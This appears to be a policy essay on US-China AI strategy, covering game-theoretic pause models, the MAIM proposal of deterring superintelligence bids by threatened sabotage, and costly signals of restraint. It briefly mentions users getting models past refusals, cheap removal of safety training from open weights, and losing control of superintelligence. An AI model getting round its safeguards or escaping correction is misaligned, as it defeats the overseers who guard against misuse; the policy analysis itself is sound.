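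An agreement that is stable at first may become unstable. Gan points out that if chips keep accumulating during a pause, a country that cheats late can advance faster than one that cheats early. In his example, the time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months after two years. Eventually the other country has too little time to respond, so cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. Joint safety research would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, neither improvement alone would sustain the agreement for much more than half of those five years.

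### How far can the models be trusted?

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. This is reasonable in one respect, because few countries have enough chips and researchers to compete. But an American president faces elections every four years, and may prefer a policy that helps before the next one. American companies can also speed up AI development on their own, then lobby the government to let them continue. An agreement that benefits both countries might still fail because it conflicts with the interests of the people who have to carry it out.

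Abraham and colleagues assume that one country gets AGI and the other never does, which may make racing look more attractive than it is. The second country might catch up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Chinese companies have learned a great deal from American models. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 2 in the RAND example, mutual restraint would become stable at a cost of 0.5 instead of 2. But a very fast intelligence explosion could turn even a short lead into a permanent one, and the evidence on its likely speed is too weak to settle which assumption is better.

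The countries in these games also know the payoffs and agree about them. Suppose instead that American leaders put the harm from acceleration at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 3. The Americans will accelerate whatever China does, and the Chinese, knowing this, will accelerate too, so the less worried government decides the outcome for both. A warning about human extinction in a Chinese Communist Party journal would then achieve little unless Washington was also worried. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises suggest that such beliefs affect choices.

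Knowing more about a rival doesn't always reduce the risk. Roussel and colleagues note that in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. A country that learns the race is nearly tied has the most to gain by skimping on safety.

Most of these models also leave out the option to attack. Abraham and colleagues count war among the harms of acceleration, but neither country in their model can choose to start one. Root's model does allow a pre-emptive strike, and that option makes the rivalry less stable. The other models may therefore understate the danger of a long lead.

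A country can also prepare for superintelligence without trying to win the race or stop it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would be useful whether or not China was racing. They would also make coming second less disastrous, which would weaken the main reason to race in every one of these games.

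## Would the threat of sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

The threat of sabotage would probably make a government more careful about openly bidding for dominance, but it is unlikely to hold back a determined government for more than a few years. A country that lost its data centres could rebuild them, and its rival would struggle to know when to attack. The threat looks more useful for buying time to reach an agreement than for permanently taking the place of an agreement.

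In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which governments would deliberately use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics of the proposal that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

### How MAIM would work

The argument is that a country has a reason to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control the system. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, a rival that keeps control can threaten other countries' security, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everybody. Chinese leaders who trusted American intentions completely might still want to stop an American project that looked reckless, and Hendrycks and Khoja think even America's allies would worry about it.

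The possible responses form an escalation ladder. The mildest are espionage and covert sabotage, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would begin near the bottom, partly to show that it was serious and partly to give its rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the threat of sabotage already acts as a deterrent. Intelligence agencies don't need a new doctrine to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare to disrupt them, because that is their ordinary job. The most advanced AI depends on huge, costly data centres that are hard to hide, and most companies protect their secrets poorly. A government that knows this should expect sabotage even if no one has announced a policy.

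Proponents of deterrence by sabotage accept that the standoff could itself go badly wrong, so they propose measures to make it more stable. Under their proposals, governments would tell each other which projects would provoke which responses. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and share enough information for a rival to tell a dangerous project from one that runs chatbots. They would also avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that a rival sees the fortification as a hostile act.

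*Superintelligence Strategy* aims above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that is fully automated rather than done by people with AI's help, because it might turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority. A country that trained a better model by ordinary methods would not be making a bid for dominance in this sense.

### Three claims that all have to hold

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that threatens sabotage:

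1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. If so, China will attack American AI projects to prevent it.
3. If China does attack, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He puts the first claim at about 70% and each of the others, given the ones before it, at about 60%, which together give roughly a 25% chance that MAIM will describe what happens. He counts the second claim as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, so his figures also imply a 17% chance of the outcome most likely to end in war, in which China causes such a delay and the United States presses on anyway. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that moderate doubts about each claim can make it unlikely that all of them are true.

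**Would China expect to lose nearly everything?** Delaney means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power. China has less reason to expect either while it has nuclear weapons that could probably survive a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the AI gap between the two countries would ever grow large enough to threaten such a loss, because progress had been fairly steady, China was only about six months behind, and it could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could still open such a gap, and that no government can stake its security on AI companies failing to achieve their stated goals.

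The claim that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance is most plausible if AI improves at a moderate speed. If progress were very slow, the United States would never get far enough ahead to dominate, and if a jump took only days, China might notice too late to stop it. Delaney expects the advance to take months to years. Under MAIM, Chinese leaders would have another reason to stop a rival's project if they came to share the fear of losing control of AI that *Qiushi* published.

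In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap. If theft worked well enough, China could prevent an American monopoly without threatening anyone.

China would be much more likely to hack American AI projects than to bomb them. Governments regularly hack each other, but Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a government might still risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, especially if its rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

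Even hacking might bring severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than such retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by the time governments accepted that doctrine, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. There may be no comparable demonstration of superintelligence before a rival would have to act.

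Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that threatening to sabotage AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the phrase, answer that it better describes the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. A threat can be both coercive and defensive, but the country making it would also decide whether its rival was bidding for dominance or just training a better product.

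It is also doubtful that China could carry out the more severe threats. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an essay based on a model of physical attacks on each country's computing power, concludes that a Chinese strike on the United States would be almost infeasible, partly because China's armed forces are much less able than America's to fight far from home. It finds that an American strike on China would also be enormously difficult, but less so. The threat in MAIM may therefore not be mutual, because China, the country that is behind, has more reason to make it but is less able to carry it out.

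The United States might well back down. Delaney argues that avoiding nuclear war is, or soon would be, a priority for the American public, and that dominance is not. China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return, so a president could present the result as a joint slowdown. But the president might fear looking weak, or dismiss China's threat because so many of its earlier "final warnings" came to nothing.

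Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any attack, protects its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. Hendrycks and Khoja think that protecting everything would take enough time and money to slow the country down, and would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions. A rival might then attack before the protection was complete. That outcome is unstable, but a leader who foresaw the attack would have a reason to negotiate first.

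An arrangement between the US and China might not satisfy Russia. Russia can't compete in AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage the leaders. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### How likely would sabotage have to be?

Rehman and his colleagues also argue that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a country from developing AI. A country that stops loses its programme, just as it would if it were sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

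A simple example shows when the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance. Suppose a country's AI industry is worth 10 to it, a successful bid would raise that to 30, and sabotage would reduce it to 0. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the bid, bidding is worth 30(1 − s) on average. A country whose only alternative is to give up AI, which is also worth 0, will bid as long as there is any chance of success. If it can instead keep its industry, worth 10, by developing AI more slowly, it will hold back once s exceeds two thirds.

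Hendrycks and Khoja rely on that second possibility. They would threaten sabotage only against especially dangerous methods, such as automated research, and leave a country free to make money from AI in other ways. Their answer to RAND is reasonable, but it requires a country to believe that its rival can distinguish those methods from other AI work and will leave the other work alone.

The probability that sabotage stops the bid, s, is not very likely to exceed two thirds, because a rival must notice the bid, decide to attack and succeed. If each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, s is only 51%. If each is 90% likely, s is 73%, which is enough to deter the bid in this example. But if the country making the bid can rebuild, so that sabotage leaves it with a payoff of 8 instead of 0, it will hold back only if s is above 91%.

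The biggest weakness of the threat is probably that the attacked country could recover. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that extensive physical attacks on computing power would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the year before it would otherwise have arrived. The attacked country could make up much of the loss by taking over its surviving chips and giving them to its leading company. These estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of chip supply and software progress, and they assume that the country keeps racing. They also leave out non-physical sabotage, whose effects nobody has measured.

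MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, reaches a similar conclusion from tabletop exercises about superintelligence. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited.

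A government could make its threat more frightening by adding punishment to sabotage. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a country that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would not be worth the retaliation. If an attack on other targets left the bidder with −20, it would hold back once s exceeded 40%. Abecassis expects MAIM would have to rely on punishment, because sabotage alone would only delay a rival with so much to gain. But he considers punishment more dangerous than denial, because each side would be threatening something close to general war.

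Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined country. Early, limited attacks would show that the rival was serious. The country would have to divert money from research to protection, and others could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. They also doubt that any government would pursue dominance against such resistance whatever the consequences. The first point is convincing if the leader is uncertain whether to race, but a leader who believes that losing means permanent subjugation may see the limited attacks as another reason to hurry.

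### Why nuclear deterrence is steadier

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence mostly in its name and in the idea that two rivals can be safer if each remains vulnerable to the other.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disrupt its AI project, and perhaps to attack more widely |
| When it would carry out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
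| How visible the trigger is | Sensors can usually detect a missile launch within minutes | Research advances gradually and largely in private |
| Whether the target can recover | Hardly, after a large nuclear attack | Probably, within a few years |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible trigger, an attacker the victim can identify, and a common understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: an ability to respond that survives an attack, a response that works, and a low risk of anyone losing control of the weapons.

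Hendrycks and Khoja think these comparisons are misplaced, because MAIM calls for acting before the danger arrives and doesn't involve retaliation. They liken it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible. They add that nuclear deterrence has lasted despite shaky assumptions.

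MAIM's proponents are right that it doesn't need every feature on the list. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and a warning is hard to understand if the victim doesn't know who sent it or why. The comparison with Iran isn't very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with and the 2025 strikes did not end the dispute.

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is timing. A government that isn't sure what its rival is doing can usually wait under nuclear deterrence, because it will still be able to retaliate, but under MAIM it may lose its last chance to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this could escalate. If American leaders think China is about to attack because it believes superintelligence is near, they have a reason to attack first, and Chinese leaders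 can anticipate this.

In the example above, holding back is the best choice for a country that faces a high enough chance of ruinous sabotage. Two such countries could deter each other, so a forum essay, *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, goes too far when it calls MAIM "demonstrably false" because it doesn't settle into an equilibrium. But deterrence would fail if one of them found a way to hide its work or recover faster. The commenter who defended MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay agrees that it is less stable than mutual assured destruction.

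### Would anyone know when to act?

In his AI Frontiers article, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the two countries could watch each other well enough. American agencies can follow China's purchases of chips more easily than its researchers' ideas. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model built with far less money and hardware than American companies were using, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

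Even good intelligence could mislead a government. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has secretly automated its AI research, and that an intelligence agency would detect this 80% of the time but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if nothing was happening. Its alarms would be right only 47% of the time, and it would still miss one real project in five. If it raised the alarm on weaker evidence, it would miss fewer projects but raise more false alarms.

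Arnold adds that a country could spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is, and that spies sent to measure a rival's progress might also steal its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for talks and transparency would help. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a mistaken report can do more harm when a government has prepared an attack and promised to use it. Starting with minor sabotage would limit the damage, because a wrongly accused country could open its data centres to inspectors before anything worse happened.

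The red line is hard to define because AI is taking over AI research gradually, and there may be no clear point at which that research stops being merely assisted by AI. A company could also keep a few people to approve whatever its AI decided, and truthfully say that humans were involved. Critics call this salami slicing, in which the leader advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

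Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that they would use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". They accept that some lines, such as "AGI", would be too vague to work. Governments could make the other lines clearer through continuing talks.

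The American grid is a weaker example than it looks, because a government can easily avoid attacking it and would gain little from doing so in peacetime. The leading AI companies, however, improve their systems every day, so a vague threat against going too far would leave them to guess which ordinary improvement would provoke sabotage. Many would probably guess that they could keep going.

Estimates of how much time a rival would have to respond also differ. MIRI warns that some people expect automated research to reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. The longer estimate seems more likely, given how long the largest training runs take. But spies might need some of those months to discover what was happening, and leaders would need more to agree on a response. Abecassis objects that drawing the line at automated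 research puts it about as late as possible, which leaves little room for error.

Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections governments can't tell whether a rival has crossed the line, so they can't make the threat precise. To avoid this, a government might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which Abecassis likens to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and rough warnings, and expect inspections to follow as both sides saw the benefit. That could work while companies' security remains poor, but the race gives them good reason to improve it.

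### A description, a policy or a step towards an agreement?

Hendrycks and his colleagues use MAIM in all three ways. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the difference between what states will do and what they should do. The defender who replied to them admitted that the paper "could have been clearer".

MAIM is at best a half-true description of the world in December 2026. Both countries could do some damage to each other's AI projects, but neither acts as though it expects the other to do so. OpenAI and Zhipu openly want AI that can do its own research or training, which is close to the activity that is supposed to provoke sabotage, yet neither government is publicly known to have threatened an attack over it. Defenders of MAIM can fairly answer that people still direct the research, so that activity hasn't begun, and that successful covert sabotage would stay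 secret. The American proposal to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI, and Hu Xijin's angry reply, suggest that MAIM could become a more accurate description.

The appeal of MAIM as a policy depends on which disaster one fears most. Someone who thinks people will almost certainly lose control of superintelligence without a long pause might accept a serious risk of war to get one. That risk would be unacceptable to someone who thinks a nuclear war would be about as bad as losing control, and that MAIM makes such a war much more likely. Delaney adds that the policy's appeal also depends on how much one would mind sharing the future with the Chinese government. An American who would mind a great deal has less reason to want a balance of power in AI.

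Delaney's list of steps for anyone who favours MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a rival can see what is going on and doesn't have to resort to missiles, but this would also make theft easier. Frelinger and Mueller recommend nearly the opposite, an AI industry that can withstand disruption. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine such resilience with mutual restraint instead of threats. A country can't fully follow both kinds of advice, though it could keep criminals out of its laboratories while leaving some of its work visible to other governments.

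MAIM makes most sense as a step towards an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say they hope to prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop cheating. A delay of one to five years would be a poor basis for a permanent standoff but might be long enough to negotiate a treaty.

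The threat would serve this purpose best if nobody had to carry it out. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* warns that time gained by an attack would be of low quality. The victim would probably move its research into fortified sites under military control and work harder on the capabilities its rival feared, and any later inspections would take place "at gunpoint". Leaders who wanted an agreement would therefore have to make the threat believable while restraining the lower-level, more tempting forms of sabotage, which their intelligence agencies find easiest to use.

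Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and a country that crossed the line would still be a long way from superintelligence, so its rival would have time to respond without panic. But countries would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would also have to accept the limit while the evidence of danger was still weak, when a government would find it hardest to justify threatening a nuclear power over a data centre.

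## Could the leading country convince its rival that it would not be attacked?

The leading country probably could not remove its rival's fear of being attacked, but it might reduce that fear enough to prevent a war. If the United States were ahead, it would have to persuade Chinese leaders that waiting was safer than striking first. This looks feasible as long as they doubt that superintelligence could overcome their nuclear weapons. If they became certain that it could, any promise Washington can make today would probably look too weak.

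In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. By restraint, they mean not threatening other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. They call making such threats "trampling". A restrained United States could still compete with China, defend its allies and try to stay ahead.

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen's *AI and Grand Strategy* (CSIS, 2026) argues for restraint in the older sense of fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. It also favours lighter regulation of AI companies and replacing soldiers with drones, which Chinese leaders might not see as restraint.

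### How much reassurance would be enough?

A rival may decide not to attack even if it isn't certain that it is safe. In one of the models that Patell and Guest use, the rival compares the harm of a war now, c, with the harm of being trampled later, V, and attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is greater than c/V. For example, Chinese leaders who thought a war would be 30% as bad as being trampled would attack only if they put the chance of being trampled above 30%.

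Doubts about American power make that target much easier to reach. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders put the risk at 34% because they were only 70% sure of each of three things. Washington could lower the risk to 29% by reducing their confidence that it would use a decisive advantage to destroy other governments from 70% to 60%. If they were certain that the United States would get such an advantage, Washington would have to reduce that confidence to 30%.

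The chance that an attack would work also matters. If a strike had a 50% chance of preventing the American advantage, Chinese leaders in this example would attack only if they put the risk above 60%.

A promise not to attack may not have to last forever, because China might expect to catch up or find another way to protect itself. IAPS notes that scepticism about large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI, seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Washington would do best to start reassuring China while that scepticism lasts.

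American restraint would not address China's other fear, that the United States will lose control of its AI. A promise not to misuse superintelligence would do little to reassure China if the US government couldn't control the system.

### What would make a promise believable?

Private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would give them too. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that burden a government enough to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's classification of these signals into four kinds, which differ in when the burden falls and whether the country's later behaviour affects its size.

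| Signal | When the country pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking the vow |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | A government spends money on mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | A government keeps paying for a base in an ally's territory |
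| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | A government deposits assets with a third party, which returns them if it behaves |

The examples of troops and bases come from the study of threats, where a government wants to show that it would fight. Showing that it would not fight is harder. Suppose a preventive war would do 10 units of harm to the United States. A restrained American government would gain nothing from dominating China, while an aggressive one would gain 50. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then get its chance at dominance. Beijing would learn nothing from such a signal, since an aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

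A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty to the United States were at least 50, even the aggressive government would have no reason to break the promise, and the restrained government would never face the penalty. Beijing still couldn't tell which kind of government it was dealing with, because both would make the promise, but it could rely on the promise from either.

A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought the United States had gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a country for breaking a promise in their later dealings with it, but they might have little power to punish one that had just become far stronger than all of them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer growing rich in a friendly world to ruling a hostile one,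 but they doubt it would be large enough.

Reducible costs avoid some of this difficulty because a government that broke its promise would lose its deposit whether or not its voters cared.

### Why might the promise not last?

All of these signals are subject to what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, an acute form of the commitment problem. A penalty that looks severe today may do little to deter a country once AI has made it much richer and stronger. If the United States deposited assets worth 10% of its annual output and its economy then grew by 30% a year, the deposit would be worth less than 1% of annual output after ten years.

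The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or what they want, may change. Suppose Chinese leaders completely trusted the current president but thought each American election had a 10% chance of bringing in someone who would use a decisive advantage against them. The chance of at least one such president would be 27% over three elections and 34% over four. If they would tolerate a risk of 30%, as in the example above, the promise would reassure them for three elections but not for four.

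Even a president who stayed in office might change as the country came close to dominance. Nobody in government has ever held that much power, so an official's long record of moderation is only weak evidence of how they would behave with it.

A country could try to avoid both problems by making an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For instance, the United States might build only AI that could not design revolutionary weapons, or that would refuse to, whoever asked. If Chinese leaders were sure that such a guarantee would hold, they would no longer need to worry about who won American elections.

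Nobody can yet give that guarantee. Users regularly get AI models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights can undo much of that training cheaply. China would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret AI system without the restriction. Even an AI that did no weapons work could make discoveries in physics or biology that human engineers then used to build weapons. If the United States blocked all such research, it would lose many of the benefits it wanted from AI.

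AI also helps build its successors, so each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the restriction would have a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. A restriction that survived reliably would have its own dangers, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make an AI permanently obey a dictator.

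### What could the United States do now?

Patell and Guest propose combining several weaker measures, most of which need no new technology. Diplomacy is the easiest. Regular talks would give Chinese officials repeated evidence of American priorities, which helps a little with type shift, and might show Washington whether its other measures were working. American diplomats could also emphasise uses of AI that would benefit China, such as eradicating diseases. But talk is weak evidence of intent, and Washington might not find out that Beijing was unconvinced until it was too late.

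The United States could also write respect for sovereignty into its AI models' specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. It has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Developers could add such a rule immediately, but they can't make a model follow it reliably, so for now the rule would only signal intent.

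Government rules on using AI could make the signal somewhat stronger. Agencies could limit access to any model with its restrictions removed, audit its use, and require a public process for changing the specification. The public process would give Beijing some warning if a later president wanted to drop the rule. But that warning might cause a crisis, since Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to act before the change took effect.

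Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. They could also share more information with Congress about the Pentagon's special access programmes, which protect its most sensitive weapons. The defence secretary can currently restrict some information about these programmes to a few people on each of the relevant congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest removing this power for weapons developed with AI and declaring that the United States would use them only in response to aggression. But a sudden change in the rules might convince Beijing that such weapons were nearly ready.

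Congress could make it harder for a president to strike first. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities without approval must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Presidents have avoided these limits. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued that it didn't need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

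New rules would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", meaning an operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. That definition might not cover an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. The reporting rules for covert action leave another gap, because a president can restrict reports to eight senior members of Congress and can keep renewing the restriction. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules as well.

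Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that legal checks would restrain a determined president. Such checks are more useful against a president who is undecided, or who would need the cooperation of officials unwilling to break the law.

### Which measures need technology that doesn't exist?

Hardware limits are the closest to being practical. Some researchers want to build devices into AI hardware that would block forbidden kinds of work, but the devices' designers said in 2025 that the technology might need several years of development. The devices would also have trouble distinguishing military research from general science.

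Patell and Guest class three further ideas as speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

**Escrow** is a deposit with a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little influence and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The basic technology exists. However, the host would have to act quickly, because a superpower might be able to take its chips back by force. The chips would also be more exposed to other countries' attacks, as Amazon's were in the Gulf.

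**Active shields**, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, since otherwise the United States could attack with the rest. Their sensors would also have to be very hard to fool, because an American general might fake an attack to unlock the weapons, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling any weapon that enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to build and check. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept that rule for the missiles it relies on to retaliate.

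Missile defence shows another weakness of active shields. Interceptors fire only at incoming missiles, so they seem to satisfy the rule. But they may still make it safer for their owner to start a war with other weapons, and a country planning a first strike would need thousands of them to stop the retaliation.

**Automatic degradation** would damage or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike. A crude version might cut power to military data centres. Patell and Guest note that China may already have a manual version, because its hackers have gained lasting access to American infrastructure in the Volt Typhoon campaign. An automatic system would give an enemy a reason to fake evidence of an American attack. The United States could also try to escape the punishment by building new systems outside the arrangement.

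### Could resilience take the place of trust?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China each formally pledge not to attack the other's AI programme. The promise in *Demonstrating Restraint* is instead about what the winner would do with its power, but Mazarr also wants the United States to avoid any impression that it would use AI to subjugate others.

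He admits that trust is too low for pledges alone to work, so his programme, "Resilient Equilibrium", has three other parts. The United States would gather better intelligence about foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to disrupt by dispersing and hardening data centres, protecting power and water systems, and preparing people for emergencies. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation, much as it would from a country with well-protected nuclear forces.

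Mazarr thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to test an AI's discoveries, and factories would have to manufacture its inventions, so neither country could suddenly dominate the other. He worries more about a growing number of separate disasters, such as a terrorist's engineered disease or an AI that causes harm by itself.

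Mazarr's programme assumes gradual change and would be much weaker in a fast intelligence explosion. The recent acceleration of AI progress makes that assumption less safe but does not refute it. Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own, but if China did the same, each country would know less about the other.

The "AGI Rideout" strategy of Frelinger and Mueller depends even less on what China believes. The name recalls nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the technology takes. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and new defences for that purpose, not to win the race or slow it down.

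The three strategies would discourage a rival from attacking in different ways. Patell and Guest try to make China less afraid of what the United States would do with a decisive advantage. Frelinger and Mueller would make an attack on American AI less likely to succeed, which could deter even leaders who believed nothing Washington said. Mazarr combines elements of both with an effort to keep the two countries roughly level, so that neither expects the other to gain a decisive advantage. If one country did pull far ahead, only Patell and Guest's strategy would address the other's greatest fear, which is how the leading country would use its advantage.

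Making the United States more resilient to attack can also make it harder to reassure China. American defences against AI-enabled missiles might look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike. Protecting the American AI industry from attack would deprive China of one of its few means of restraining the United States.

Resilience could still reduce the fear of coming second. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) of RAND expects costly AI accidents to become normal, so that a country's success will depend on AI's benefits minus the damage. Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents and misuse, while a slower but more careful country gains 7 and loses 2. The slower country comes out ahead, with 5 against 4. This would do more to reassure a government worried about economic decline than one that expected its rival to disarm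 it.

RAND has since recommended delaying the choice of a single strategy. Under its "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The plan includes emergency preparations and tools for verifying possible agreements.

### Is restraint a concession, and who would be making it?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would make the United States safer, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging to the country even if it won. This is their reply to American critics who might object that restraint gives China something for nothing. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of to win a nuclear war. Americans who never wanted to destroy the Chinese government would give up very little by accepting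 restraint.

But some measures would have drawbacks. Limits on AI could hold back useful research, and assets left abroad might be lost. China might also learn that threatening war wins concessions, and ask for more. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and would confine the promise to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Anyone who thinks a preventive war very unlikely, as Burdette and Demelash do, should accept only the measures with smaller drawbacks.

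The other common objection is that companies build the most powerful AI, so a promise by the government would not address the threat. Patell and Guest reply that governments would be the ones to use it against other countries. The Pentagon has already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million, and it may work more closely with such companies in future. Chinese leaders may also believe these ties are closer than they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program learned to play Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, even though DeepMind is based in London.

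This is a good reason for the government to make promises, but the companies would still have to help keep them, because they write the specifications for their own models. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows that the government and the companies don't always cooperate. Beijing would also want to know what would happen if a president ordered a company to remove the rule about sovereignty from a military version of its model.

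### What would China have to promise in return?

Patell and Guest discuss American promises and leave those of other countries to future research. While it was behind, China would probably have to convince Washington that it would not attack American AI. If it took the lead, it would probably have to promise not to use its AI to destroy the American government.

To make the first promise believable, China could withdraw its hackers from American power and water systems. It would give up access that could be valuable in a war, but American investigators could never be sure they had found every intrusion. Washington would probably have to offer something similar, such as a pledge to leave Chinese data centres alone. CNAS's proposal to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI would make that pledge harder to believe.

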